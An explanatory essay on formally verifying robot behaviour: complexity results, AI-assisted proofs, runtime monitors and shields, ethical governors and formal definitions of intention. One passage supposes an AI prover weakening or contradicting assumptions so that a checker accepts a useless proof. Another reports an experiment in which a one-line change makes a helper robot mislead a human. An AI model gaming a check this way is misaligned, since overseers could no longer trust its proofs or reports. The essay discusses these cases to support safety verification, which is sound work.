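*NP* contains the problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and *EXPSPACE* contains those it can solve with an exponential amount. A "complete" problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. Großmann cites the results for LTL, ReLU networks and transformers.

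Checking an LTL formula takes time proportional to the number of states in the model, but the time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, because a long formula may need a huge automaton. The automaton for the formula about calls for help needed only two states. In practice, the main difficulty is usually the size of the model rather than the length of the formula.

In a ReLU network, each unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. Once you know which units are active, meaning that they pass on their inputs, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active units. As with the hospital robot's runs, a solver can rule out many patterns at once. A single input can prove that the network violates a property, and is easy to check, but there may be no equally short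 proof that no such input exists.

Nobody knows whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time (this is the P versus NP question), so showing that a problem is NP-complete does not prove that it needs exponential time. The problem for the transformers in the table is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that some cases need an exponential amount of memory, whatever the method.

Synthesis from an unrestricted LTL specification requires even more computation. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), a case study of how well engineers can use these tools, reports that it takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. If the time limit for a formula of length n is 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, adding one symbol squares that limit. Engineers therefore often accept the narrower GR(1) format, which has efficient synthesis algorithms.

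These results all describe the worst case, which the hospital can avoid by choosing a robot with a small decision layer.

### Proofs written by AI

Even when a proof exists, finding it has traditionally taken a lot of expert work. In the proofs about ground robots, KeYmaera carried out 85% of the steps automatically. People supplied most of the rest, including the crucial invariants. Suggesting invariants is a good task for AI because a candidate is hard to think of but comparatively easy to check. If an AI system suggests a wrong invariant, the proof checker rejects it and the system can try again, so users need to trust only the checker.

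This could greatly reduce the work of verification, as Philipp's experiment with AI coding agents suggests. That may matter even more after a robot enters service, because a change to the program can invalidate the old proof. If a new proof takes only a few hours of computing, the manufacturer can verify every update.

AI does not remove the limits on what a procedure can decide. Any reliable proof system still leaves infinitely many compliant robots without a proof, no matter how good the program that searches for one. But manufacturers can design robots to be easy to verify, and for these robots the main obstacle was often the labour of proving that they comply.

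Even if proofs become easier to produce, the hospital still has to decide what to prove. Großmann separately asks what a system's target should be, what people actually want, and how this changes over time. An AI system could suggest answers and translate them into formulas, but a proof checker would confirm only that the program satisfies the formula, not that the formula is a good one.

A proof also cannot supply facts about the ward, such as how fast people move there. The hospital robot keeps 1.70 metres away from people because its engineers assumed that nobody moves faster than 1 metre per second. If a child runs at 3 metres per second, the same formula requires 3.90 metres. The theorem is valid for both speeds, so engineers can find out which one to use only by observing the ward.

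An AI system whose only goal is to finish a proof might make the assumptions worse. It could set people's maximum speed to zero, which makes the theorem easier to prove but useless in a corridor where people walk. It could also add two contradictory assumptions, from which any statement follows, including that the robot is safe. The checker would accept both proofs. People therefore still need to read the specification and the assumptions, but they can leave the proof to the computer.

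The proof's assumptions about the ward may also be wrong, or the ward may change. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest reusing the environment model after the robot has started work, to check whether its surroundings still match those assumptions.

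## What can be checked or enforced while a robot runs

A hospital that cannot prove what a robot's controller will do can put a second program, called a *monitor*, between the controller and the wheels. The monitor checks the robot's behavior during the run and either reports violations or prevents them. It doesn't have to predict the whole run, because at each step it has a record of what has happened so far and the controller's next proposed command. How much it can check or enforce with this information depends on the property.

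### Safety and liveness

Model checkers treat safety and liveness properties differently, and the difference matters even more for monitors. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions that most researchers now use. Like Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, they treat a property P as a set of infinite runs. If we call any finite beginning of a run an *opening*, the definitions are:

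- P is a safety property if every run outside P has an opening that no continuation can repair. In symbols, if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β, where σᵢ is the first i passes of σ and β is an infinite continuation.
- P is a liveness property if every opening has at least one continuation that puts the whole run in P. In symbols, for every finite α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

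The second definition is easy to meet. For example, the rule that an alert eventually follows every call for help meets it, because even if an opening contains a thousand unanswered calls, a single alert after them would answer them all.

The definition allows any continuation that someone could write down, including ones that the robot can no longer produce. If the robot is lying at the bottom of the stairs with a broken radio, a hospital would not expect an alert, but the run so far has not violated the liveness property, because the definition still allows an alert as the next output.

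Here is how some of the hospital robot's possible duties sort out.

| Duty | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never move while the sensor reports a person ahead | safety | one forbidden move settles the matter |
| Eventually answer every call for help | liveness | the answer may still come |
| Answer every call within 600 passes | safety | the 601st silent pass settles the matter |
| Keep making deliveries forever | liveness | the next delivery may still come |
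| Keep the drawer locked until reaching the right patient, and do reach her | both | opening it early is irreparable, but arriving late is not |
| Take a route that does not reveal the patient's illness | neither | one run is not enough to judge it |

The drawer rule combines a safety property with a liveness property, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is such a combination. The safety part of a property P contains every run that, at each step, could still be continued into a run in P. The liveness part excludes the runs that meet this condition but are not in P. If someone could define "acts ethically" as a set of runs, it would split in the same way, and the safety part would be much easier to monitor than the liveness part.

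The table also shows that the duty to answer calls becomes a safety property when it has a deadline of 600 passes, or one minute at ten passes per second. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* describes the same change for shared computers. A rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever becomes a safety property if it sets a maximum waiting time.

### What a monitor can judge

A monitor that only reports can give three verdicts: the run has violated the property, the run is certain to satisfy it, or the outcome is still undecided. If the property is "never moves while a person is ahead", the monitor can report a violation but can never confirm that the robot will always comply. It can report that the robot has satisfied "delivers a parcel at least once" after the first delivery, but it can never report that the robot has failed to do so.

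A runtime monitor can never report that a robot has satisfied or violated "eventually answers every call", because whatever the robot has done so far, it could still go on to answer every call or never answer the next one. The monitor could, however, display how many calls are waiting.

A monitor can't enforce the exact rule about revealing an illness, because a single run doesn't show whether the robot has broken it. Suppose the robot passes the pharmacy on its way to a patient with HIV. Whether this reveals anything depends on the route the robot would have taken to a patient with a broken leg, which is not part of the run. Schneider discusses the same difficulty with rules about the flow of information in computers. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, for example that the robot always takes the same route to a given room.

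### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's main result is that a monitor that prevents violations by stopping the system can enforce only safety properties. This follows from three requirements. The monitor has to evaluate each run without comparing it to other runs. It cannot allow an unacceptable opening that later steps might repair, because the system might end before the repair. It also has to reject every bad run after a finite time.

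For many rules the monitor can be tiny. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "not read" and "read", and switches to "read" when the program opens a file. In that state, it stops the program if it is about to send anything. A hospital could use such a monitor to prevent a robot from sending messages after it has opened a patient's record. The hard part would be listing every way the robot can send a message, including ones its designers have forgotten.

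Even some safety properties are beyond a monitor of this kind. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish between events that a monitor can block and events that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this by blocking logins until the clock has ticked often enough.
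- The system must deliver within three time units of a request. A monitor cannot enforce this by stopping the system, because the event that completes the violation is a tick of the clock.

In general, a monitor can enforce a rule only if the event that completes a violation is always one the monitor can prevent, not just observe. The monitor must also be able to determine whether to allow any sequence of events that begins a run. If finite automata describe the rule, an algorithm can decide whether such a monitor exists and, if so, construct it.

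On a ward, the monitor can block the robot's actions but not people's movements. It can therefore guarantee at most that the robot is never moving when it touches someone, which is also the most that the proofs about ground robots guarantee.

Schneider correctly points out that the deadline becomes enforceable if the rule counts the system's steps instead of seconds, but this is not much use to a patient. A monitor could enforce "answers every call within 600 passes" by switching the robot off after pass 599, with the patient still on the floor. The robot would not break the rule because it would never reach pass 601.

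### Replacing an action

Stopping a robot is a physical action, whereas stopping a computer program usually leaves things as they are. A drone with its motors off falls, and a delivery robot needs time and distance to come to rest. A robot's run never ends, so a "stopped" robot is one that outputs "idle" in every pass. A monitor therefore always replaces one action with another, and designers must choose the replacement.

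A monitor that can add actions as well as suppress them can enforce duties to act. If a call is still unanswered at pass 600, the monitor sends the alert itself. Basin and colleagues credit Ligatti and others with formal models of such monitors.

The hospital can enforce the liveness property "eventually answers every call" by having a monitor enforce the 600-pass deadline, since a robot that always answers within 600 passes also answers eventually. However, Schneider notes that a stricter rule may forbid acceptable runs, and that the strictest possible rule forbids every run.

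Monitors that can only stop a robot are easy to combine, because the robot satisfies all their rules if each monitor can stop it. Monitors that can also add actions may require conflicting ones, as the hospital's two rules about the emergency bed would, so somebody has to resolve the conflict before the robot reaches the doorway.

### Enforcing what nobody can decide

A monitor can enforce properties that no procedure can decide. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, shows that an analysis required to accept or reject every program before it runs can enforce exactly the decidable properties. A monitor only needs to check a finite way ahead, far enough to detect whether the next step would violate the property.

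No procedure can decide, for every robot program, whether the robot ever moves while its sensor reports a person ahead. But a monitor can prevent this in every robot with a single instruction that replaces the controller's "move" output with "idle" whenever the sensor reports a person ahead. This works even if the controller simulates an arbitrary Turing machine and starts issuing forbidden moves once that machine halts, because the monitor replaces each of them.

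This does not contradict Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's theorem. Their proof requires at least one robot that violates the property, and no monitored robot does, so the property is trivial within the family of monitored robots. Adding the monitor changes the robots without determining whether the original ones satisfy the property.

### A shield at work

A monitor that replaces dangerous actions is often called a *shield*, and the program that takes over is a *backup controller*. The stopping component that Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis built for their nuclear inspection robot in 2025 is a simple example.

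Suppose the hospital robot now has a learned controller that nobody has verified. The robot cruises at 1 metre per second, and it speeds up and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Each pass lasts half a second, and the engineers assume that nobody approaches faster than 1 metre per second. The shield must ensure that the robot is never moving when it touches a person. Its backup controller only brakes.

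Braking from full speed takes one second. In that time the robot rolls 0.5 metres and a person can walk 1 metre, so the gap can shrink by 1.5 metres. If the robot drives on for another pass first, the gap can shrink by a further metre. The shield therefore allows full speed only if the nearest person is more than 2.5 metres away. It does the same calculation for lower speeds, as in this run, in which someone walks towards the robot:

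| Pass | Speed (m/s) | Distance to person (m) | Distance needed to drive (m) | Controller proposes | Robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.20 | 2.50 | drive | drive |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.20 | 2.50 | drive | drive |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.20 | 2.50 | drive | brake |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.38 | drive | brake |
| 5 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.25 | drive | stay still |
| 20 | 0 | 5.00 | 1.25 | drive | drive |

The controller proposes the same action in every pass, even when it would be dangerous. In pass 3 the person is still more than two metres away, but if the robot drove on, the gap could be 1.2 metres by pass 4, and braking from full speed can use up 1.5 metres. Pass 3 is therefore the last one in which braking is certain to stop the robot in time. The person stops 0.7 metres from the robot, which waits until the corridor is clear.

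A proof of this shield depends on the braking distance, the assumption about walking speed and a few lines of code. The controller isn't part of the proof, so the manufacturer can retrain it every week without affecting the guarantee.

### Detecting danger in time

The shield works only if it can detect an impending violation in time to prevent it. If the sensor's range is only 2 metres, a robot at full speed may already be too close to stop in time when it first detects a person. The shield would then have to limit the robot's speed according to the sensor's range.

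The assumptions about people also have to hold, and a running child would break the one about walking speed. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows how a monitor can check such assumptions. One of its examples is a cruise control with four yes/no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating.

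These inputs have 16 combinations. If the engineers assume that nobody presses both pedals at once, the model checker has to consider only 12. A program that crashes when the driver presses both would pass this check. Ferrando and colleagues therefore use the same description to generate the model for the proof and the monitor that runs while the car is driving, so that the monitor can detect any event excluded from the proof. They tried this on the cruise control and on a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity.

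Detecting a false assumption does not restore the guarantee. When the monitor detects that both pedals are down, the car is already in a situation the proof doesn't cover, so it needs a fail-safe that works without the assumption. The shield on the ward has the same problem with the running child, because it can measure her speed only after she starts to run.

### When no action is safe

A shield also needs a safe action in every situation the robot can get into. Suppose the robot is halfway through a fire door when the alarm goes off, with one patient fallen in front of it and another standing behind it. The robot will hit someone if it moves in either direction, but if it stays, it will hold the door open and let smoke through.

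At that point no shield can help. A better shield would have kept the robot out of the doorway until there was room for it on the far side. A reactive synthesis tool can compute such precautions. The shield then blocks any action that leads to a state the tool has ruled out as unsafe.

If the tool removes the starting state, no shield can enforce all the rules. For example, people could collapse on the far side of the door just after the robot enters. The hospital then has to change the building, add an assumption, or decide which rule the robot should break. A car at high speed on a busy road easily runs into the same problem, because stopping in the fast lane isn't safe either.

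### Do the theorems rule out ethical governors?

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen draw a much broader conclusion, writing that their results rule out "so-called ethical governors", monitors meant to prevent robots from acting unethically while they operate.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed the best-known governor of this kind, for armed drones. Its name comes from the mechanical governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the drone's controller and its weapons, and works as follows:

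1. The controller proposes to attack a target.
2. The governor turns the sensor data and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions and obligations taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies or if no obligation calls for the attack.
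4. Otherwise it searches for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected damage to civilians and buildings within a set limit. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

In one simulation, the drone came across enemy soldiers at a funeral. The controller, set to attack every identified enemy, proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor allowed an attack from a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It applied its rules correctly in both cases, but whether the possible deaths in the taxi were acceptable depended on a table of permitted damage, which the designers had filled with hypothetical values.

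Arkin thinks the idea applies beyond weapons. In an interview with Robohub, he said his group had also developed an "intervening" ethical governor for health care.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's 2021 report uses the term "ethical governor" differently, for a means of *verifying* that the interactions of given robots will always be ethical. This is the module in their proof about robots' messages, where a robot defeats it by consulting it and doing the opposite.

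Arkin's governor checks an action the controller has already chosen, so it doesn't have to predict the choice. Suppose such a governor filters the messages to the robot at the junction, where a patient is lying in the right-hand corridor. If a contrary sender proposes "go right", the governor blocks the message and sends "go left" instead. A contrary robot can defeat a check only by choosing its action after the check, and the filter doesn't let it do that.

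The theorem about undecidable properties doesn't rule out this governor either, for the same reason it doesn't rule out the one-instruction monitor. A governor can enforce the rule on every robot equipped with one if the rule is a safety property, the governor can check each proposed action in time, and a safe alternative is always available. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's claim is too strong, because their results rule out a universal procedure for judging robots but not a working filter on a robot's actions.

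### Where a filter is not enough

Much of ethics can't be enforced by blocking proposed actions, however. Arkin's governor examines only proposals to use lethal force. If the drone flies past a drowning child, the controller has proposed no attack, so the governor has nothing to block. A governor that enforced a duty to help would have to recognise that the child is in trouble, choose an action and start it by some deadline.

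A filter can also detect a harm too late. Suppose the hospital robot gives a patient tablets to which she is allergic. The governor receives only the proposal "open drawer 3", as it does on every other delivery. The hospital can add a check if the allergy is in her record, but if nobody knows about it, the harm appears the next morning, when no replacement action can undo it. Similarly, if a robot tells a patient that a nurse is on her way, this becomes a broken promise only later, when nobody has come.

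Judging some actions raises the halting problem again, as it did with the software for the railway switch. "Never installs software that will eventually hurt someone" is a safety property, because the forbidden act happens at a definite moment. But the governor cannot always determine at that moment whether the act is forbidden, so it has to enforce a stricter rule, such as refusing all software that comes without a checkable proof that it will not hurt anyone.

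### A robot that tries to rescue others

Some researchers have built governors that evaluate actions by their predicted consequences, so these governors can initiate actions as well as veto them. In an experiment published in 2014, Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu used small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for people and wandered towards an area that represented a hole in the floor. Another robot repeatedly simulated the results of its possible actions, and moved to intercept a "person" when it predicted a fall.

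The robot rescued the "person" when only one was in danger. When two were in danger, it sometimes saved one and occasionally both, but in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither because it lost too much time switching between them as its predictions changed.

Each switch may have been reasonable given the latest prediction, yet the run as a whole failed. This is a serious problem for a governor that starts afresh in every cycle. It can obey a prohibition such as "don't move now" one cycle at a time, but a rescue takes many cycles, so the robot has to remember which rescue it has begun. A rule that the robot must stay with its first choice unless that rescue becomes impossible would probably have saved more "people" here, though it would do badly if the second person were much closer to the hole.

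### The shell game

A governor with the power to act can also do more damage if someone changes it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. One robot played a human and headed for one of the buttons. Only the other robot, its assistant, had information about which button was which.

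About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: do nothing, go to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. For each action it predicted where both robots would end up. It then gave each robot a score based on its final distance, d, in metres from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot that ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one that ends up a metre away from it scores more than 0.99. The assistant chose the action with the highest total, as long as the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2. Vanderelst and Winfield made three versions, which differed in a single line of code:

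- The ethical version used the human's score. When the "human" approached the wrong button, the assistant pointed to the right one.
- The competitive version used the assistant's own score. The assistant went to the right button itself, and blocked the "human" if she was heading there too.
- The aggressive version used the human's score with a minus sign. When the "human" approached the right button, the assistant pointed to the wrong one.

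They show 18 trials. In each version, the "human" starts towards the right button three times and towards the wrong one three times. The sample is small, but the conclusion hardly depends on statistics, because the effect of the minus sign is clear from the formula. The experiment gives little evidence of how easily such a robot could mislead real people, because the "human" was programmed to go wherever the assistant pointed.

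The kind of governor matters. If someone reverses the test in the braking shield, the robot loses its protection, but the shield can still only brake. The assistant predicted what the human would do and could influence her, so reversing its score made it work against her. A robot needs the same abilities to fulfill a duty to help.

Schneider's monitors depend on the system being unable to alter them, but a robot must also be protected from tampering by people. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making a robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server, though they doubted that this would stop a determined hacker. In the 2016 version of their paper, they still advocated ethical robots, with laws to prevent misuse. By the 2018 version, they seriously doubted that safety-critical robots such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all.

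In 2016 the robot would shut down if the server did not confirm the rules, whereas in 2018 it would carry on without its ethical layer. Shutting down is probably better for a robot that delivers medicines, because a nurse can deliver them instead, but a driverless car on a motorway should presumably keep steering.

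## What can be proved about a robot's intentions

Suppose the hospital buys a robot that can open doors and has a sensor that reports whether anyone is standing behind the door ahead. The sensor reports a patient there, and the robot opens the door and hits her. At least two programs could have produced this run. A *careless* robot opens every closed door on its route because its programmer forgot to use the new sensor, while a *hostile* robot opens a door only when somebody is behind it.

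The record of that afternoon contains the same readings and actions in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which program was running. The robots differ only in what they do in other situations.

| Robot | Somebody behind the door | Nobody behind the door |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | opens | opens |
| Hostile | opens | waits |
| Careful | waits | opens |
| Idle | waits | waits |

To prove that its robot will never hit a patient on purpose, a hospital needs a definition of "on purpose" that a computer can check. The definition can be structural, based on whether the program contains a goal or plan, or counterfactual, based on what would have changed the robot's choice.

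### Goals and plans in the program

Some robot programs are written in languages based on beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). Such a program stores an explicit list of beliefs about the world, a list of goals and a set of plans. Each plan applies to a particular goal under particular beliefs. For example, a hospital robot might have a plan to open the door ahead and drive through, which applies when its goal is to deliver medicine and it believes that the door is closed and nobody is behind it.

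A computer can look up a robot's intentions in an agent-based program. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) say that a robot intends something if that thing is one of its goals and the program has selected a plan that can achieve it.

This makes intention a syntactic property. A programmer could give the careless robot the goal "hit a patient", with a plan that opens whichever door the robot would have opened anyway. The robot would then intend to hit patients, but its runs would be the same as before. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply directly.

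Anyone can search a program's text for the goal "hit a patient", but finding it doesn't show that the robot will ever adopt it. Whether the robot will do so can be undecidable, for the same reason as whether a program ever reads outside an array.

### What would have changed the choice

The careless robot opened the door to deliver medicine. If the medicine had already arrived, it would have left the door shut. If something other than the door had been about to hit the patient anyway, the robot would still have opened the door, because it had medicine to deliver. It therefore intended the delivery and not the injury.

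*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turns this kind of reasoning into a definition. It describes an agent by its probabilistic beliefs about what causes what and by a utility function, which scores each possible outcome by how much the agent wants it. To test whether the agent acted to affect an outcome, you fix that outcome at the value the action would have given it. If some alternative action is then at least as good for the agent, the outcome was a reason for the original action.

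A test for intention has to consider outcomes together as well as one at a time. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he would gain from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so testing each death separately would imply that he intended neither. The definition therefore uses the smallest group of outcomes that would leave him no reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway. Here that group contains both deaths, so he intended both.

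Searching through groups of outcomes could take a lot of computation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is harder than NP-complete problems, but it takes only polynomial time if there is a fixed limit on how many outcomes the agent might be trying to affect.

The verdict also depends on which alternatives the examiner considers. Suppose a man can either save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or save George without ruining them. He saves George. If the examiner compares this with doing nothing, the man intended only to save George, but if the examiner compares it with saving Tom and Jim, the man also intended to spare his shoes.

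Whether a robot intended a harm also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose a robot uses a door to push a patient out of its way. If the examiner's model has one variable for the push and another for the injury, the robot intended the push but not the injury, because it would have pushed her even if the push were certain not to hurt her. If a single variable covers both, the robot intended to injure her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same ambiguity in a version of the trolley problem, and accept that people may disagree about which model is right. Since a manufacturer facing a lawsuit will presumably prefer two variables, a hospital should agree on the model before any incident.

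### Changing the world to find a reason

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) identifies a flaw in this definition. Consider a program that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches. It earns the most when the user falls asleep with the app running, although it can't make that happen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule treats the best possible result as the intended one, so the program would intend people to watch only when they are asleep.

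To avoid this, Ward and colleagues fix outcomes only in particular circumstances. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let π′ be an alternative policy. The agent intends the outcomes Y in the circumstances W if, for some π′,

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when Y is fixed, in W, at the values π would give it,

and no smaller Y or W makes this true. The sleeping user drops out, because that user "watches" under every policy. More generally, Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model of the world.

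Another of their theorems can be used to prove that a robot lacks an intention. An agent can intend an outcome only if its model contains a causal path from its decision to the outcome, and from there to its utility. If nothing the robot values depends on whether a patient gets hit, even indirectly, the robot can't intend to hit her. Few robots would meet this condition in practice. A robot that values a clear corridor has such a path, because pushing a patient aside clears the corridor. So does a robot whose designers penalise it for hitting people, even though the penalty makes it try to avoid them, so finding a path doesn't prove that the robot has the intention.

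This requires knowing the robot's beliefs and utilities, which a manufacturer may not disclose or even know. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which the examiner guarantees an outcome in the real environment and observes whether the agent changes its policy. The two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy, however the examiner changes the world, and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better.

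Researchers have applied the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which a player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the coin was put in front of an AI system trained on the game, the system still carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its policy. Another system, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was put in front of it.

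The hospital can run a similar test by telling a robot that another robot has already delivered the medicine. The careless robot turns back, but the hostile robot still opens the door if somebody is behind it.

Such a test can mislead, because guaranteeing an outcome may also give the agent information. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence revealed what the instructions were for. A message about the medicine could also reveal to the hospital robot that somebody is testing it.

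The behavioural definition also covers very simple machines. A thermostat stops heating when the room is already warm, so by this definition it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this breadth and consider the definition more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. The breadth matters less to a hospital than to a philosopher, because a hospital would want to know if a device sought out patients to hit, whether or not the device had a mind.

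### Properties that compare runs

The behavioural test compares what a robot does in different situations, so one run is not enough. A property that depends on the whole set of a robot's runs, and not on each run separately, is a *hyperproperty*. The ban on routes that reveal a patient's illness was one example. This rule is another:

*If the robot opens a door with somebody behind it, it would also have opened that door with nobody behind it, had everything else been the same.*

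Of the four robots in the table, only the hostile one breaks this rule. The rule is much simpler than a full definition of intention, but it still excludes a robot that opens doors because people are behind them.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen define a property as a set of permitted runs, but no such set can express the rule about doors. For simplicity, suppose that each run contains one door and one decision. The careless robot and the idle robot both obey the rule, so the set has to include the run in which the careless robot opens the door into somebody and the run in which the idle robot waits with nobody there. But those are the hostile robot's only two runs, so it would pass as well.

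Theorem 1, their undecidability result, therefore doesn't cover this rule. The proof still works if the two conditions for regularity apply to whole behaviours instead of single runs:

- If a behaviour violates the property, it still does when the same number of idle passes comes before every run.
- If idling forever violates the property, so does every behaviour in which the robot idles forever after some fixed number of passes.

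The rule about doors meets the first condition because a hostile robot that idles for a day is just as hostile afterwards. It meets the second because an idle robot never opens a door. The construction therefore still works if we replace the reckless robot with a hostile one, so no procedure can decide for every robot program whether it obeys the rule.

If a robot has a fixed amount of memory, a computer can decide whether detecting somebody behind a door ever makes the robot open a door it would otherwise leave closed. A model checker runs two copies of the robot's model side by side and gives them the same readings until they reach a door. One copy's sensor then reports somebody behind the door, and the other's reports nobody. The checker searches for a case in which only the first copy opens the door. If the model has 32 states, the checker has at most 1,024 pairs of states to search.

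### The robot that knew

The rule about doors doesn't exclude every robot that a hospital would blame. Suppose an *indifferent* robot uses the new sensor, concludes that opening the door will hit the patient, and opens it anyway to be on time. It opens doors whether or not anybody is behind them, so it behaves the same way as the careless robot. It also didn't intend the injury in Ward and colleagues' sense, because it would still have opened the door if the patient had been guaranteed to get hit anyway.

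Ward and colleagues' definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent, where the agent wants the result. Indirect intent covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. A person who bombs a plane to collect the insurance indirectly intends the deaths on board, even if the payout doesn't depend on them.

Because the careless and indifferent robots behave identically, no test of their behaviour can tell them apart. An examiner must check whether the program contained the belief that somebody was behind the door. A BDI program stores such beliefs explicitly.

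### Checking choices against beliefs

Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue in *Verifying autonomous systems* that the most important thing to prove about an autonomous system is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They don't try to prove what happens in the world after the choice.

One reason is that nobody can build a perfect model of the world. The other is that we judge people in a similar way, considering them safe if they take account of all the information they have and competently choose the safest option they can see. If a verified robot still causes harm, its beliefs must have been inaccurate, and Fisher, Dennis and Webster would call it "innocent".

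In *Verifying autonomous systems* they write the requirement as a formula. With B for "the robot believes", I for "the robot intends", and F and G for "eventually" and "always" as before, it becomes

B(φ → F bad) → G ¬I φ.

One property to check is that the robot never intends to achieve a goal if it believes that doing so will eventually lead to something bad. The checking tool that Dennis and colleagues use accepts only beliefs about simple facts, not beliefs about what will eventually happen. A hospital would therefore have to give its robot a belief such as "opening this door will hit someone" and check that the robot never intends to open the door while it holds that belief.

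The tool is called AJPF, short for Agent Java PathFinder, and the method has these steps:

1. Engineers go through the robot's program and list everything it can learn from outside, such as "door closed" or "person behind door".
2. AJPF runs the program on a modified Java virtual machine, the software that executes Java programs. The modified version can save a state of the program and return to it later.
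3. Whenever the program reads its sensors, AJPF tries every combination of the listed items.
4. In each state, AJPF looks up the program's beliefs, goals and selected plans, and checks them against the formula with a Büchi automaton, as in ordinary model checking.
5. If some path violates the formula, AJPF returns that path to the engineers.

AJPF checks the decision program itself, so nobody has to write a separate model of it that might contain mistakes. This is typically much slower than checking a model, and it works only if the number of different states is finite.

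Trying every combination of inputs lets engineers start without assumptions about the world. Some properties then fail, and engineers add an assumption only where a proof needs it. Dennis and colleagues want these assumptions to be visible to the people who rely on the proof, instead of hidden in a detailed model of the environment.

### Rescue robots, satellites and aircraft

Fisher, Dennis and Webster proved that whenever a simulated robot searching for earthquake survivors believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The robot may still leave somebody under the rubble whom its sensors missed. If you assume that the sensors detect everyone and the motors work, you can derive that either the robot will find the survivor or the area really is empty.

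A second robot lifts the rubble. Nobody can prove that it will eventually believe the survivor is free, because more rubble might keep turning up. The result that was proved instead assumes that whenever this robot intends to free someone, it eventually believes the rubble is clear. Under that assumption, whenever it receives a message that the other robot has found a survivor, it eventually believes that the survivor is free.

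A satellite has to follow a set path, but gas escaping from a broken fuel line can push it off course. No proof about the satellite's decisions can rule that out. Formal verification could still prove that if the satellite believes it has left its path, it will eventually intend to return, though it might fail to do so.

Failed proofs were also useful. Trying to prove that the satellite would eventually return to its path, under suitable conditions, exposed several bugs. In one, a request to move elsewhere arrived while the satellite was dealing with the broken fuel line, and the satellite could end up trying to reach two places at once. Each intention was harmless by itself, so checking only for bad intentions would have missed the problem.

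Formal verification of a pilotless aircraft's decision program proved that whenever the program believes something is approaching head-on, it believes that the aircraft's direction is to the right, as the rules of the air require. Both conditions are about the program's beliefs, so the aircraft could satisfy them while flying straight on with a jammed rudder. The result is therefore useful only together with evidence about the sensors and controls.

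Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that certifying an ordinary aircraft usually involves assuming that the pilot will try to keep it safe. A model checker can check every decision a decision program might make, which nobody can do for a pilot. This is an advantage over people, although the proof doesn't cover the rest of the aircraft.

### Acting for the right reasons

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, applied the same method to a robot with an ethical layer. The layer simulates the likely results of possible actions and passes them to a BDI program, which chooses among the actions. The layer can also produce its own plans when doing nothing might let somebody come to harm. Its example rules were Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and protect itself,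 in that order of priority.

Bremner and colleagues tested the layer on real robots and verified that its decision program obeys the three laws. They describe it as the first robot controller of this kind with formally verified ethical reasoning. In their view, it is possible to show that a robot in an unpredictable world acts "for the right reasons", but not that it always does the right thing.

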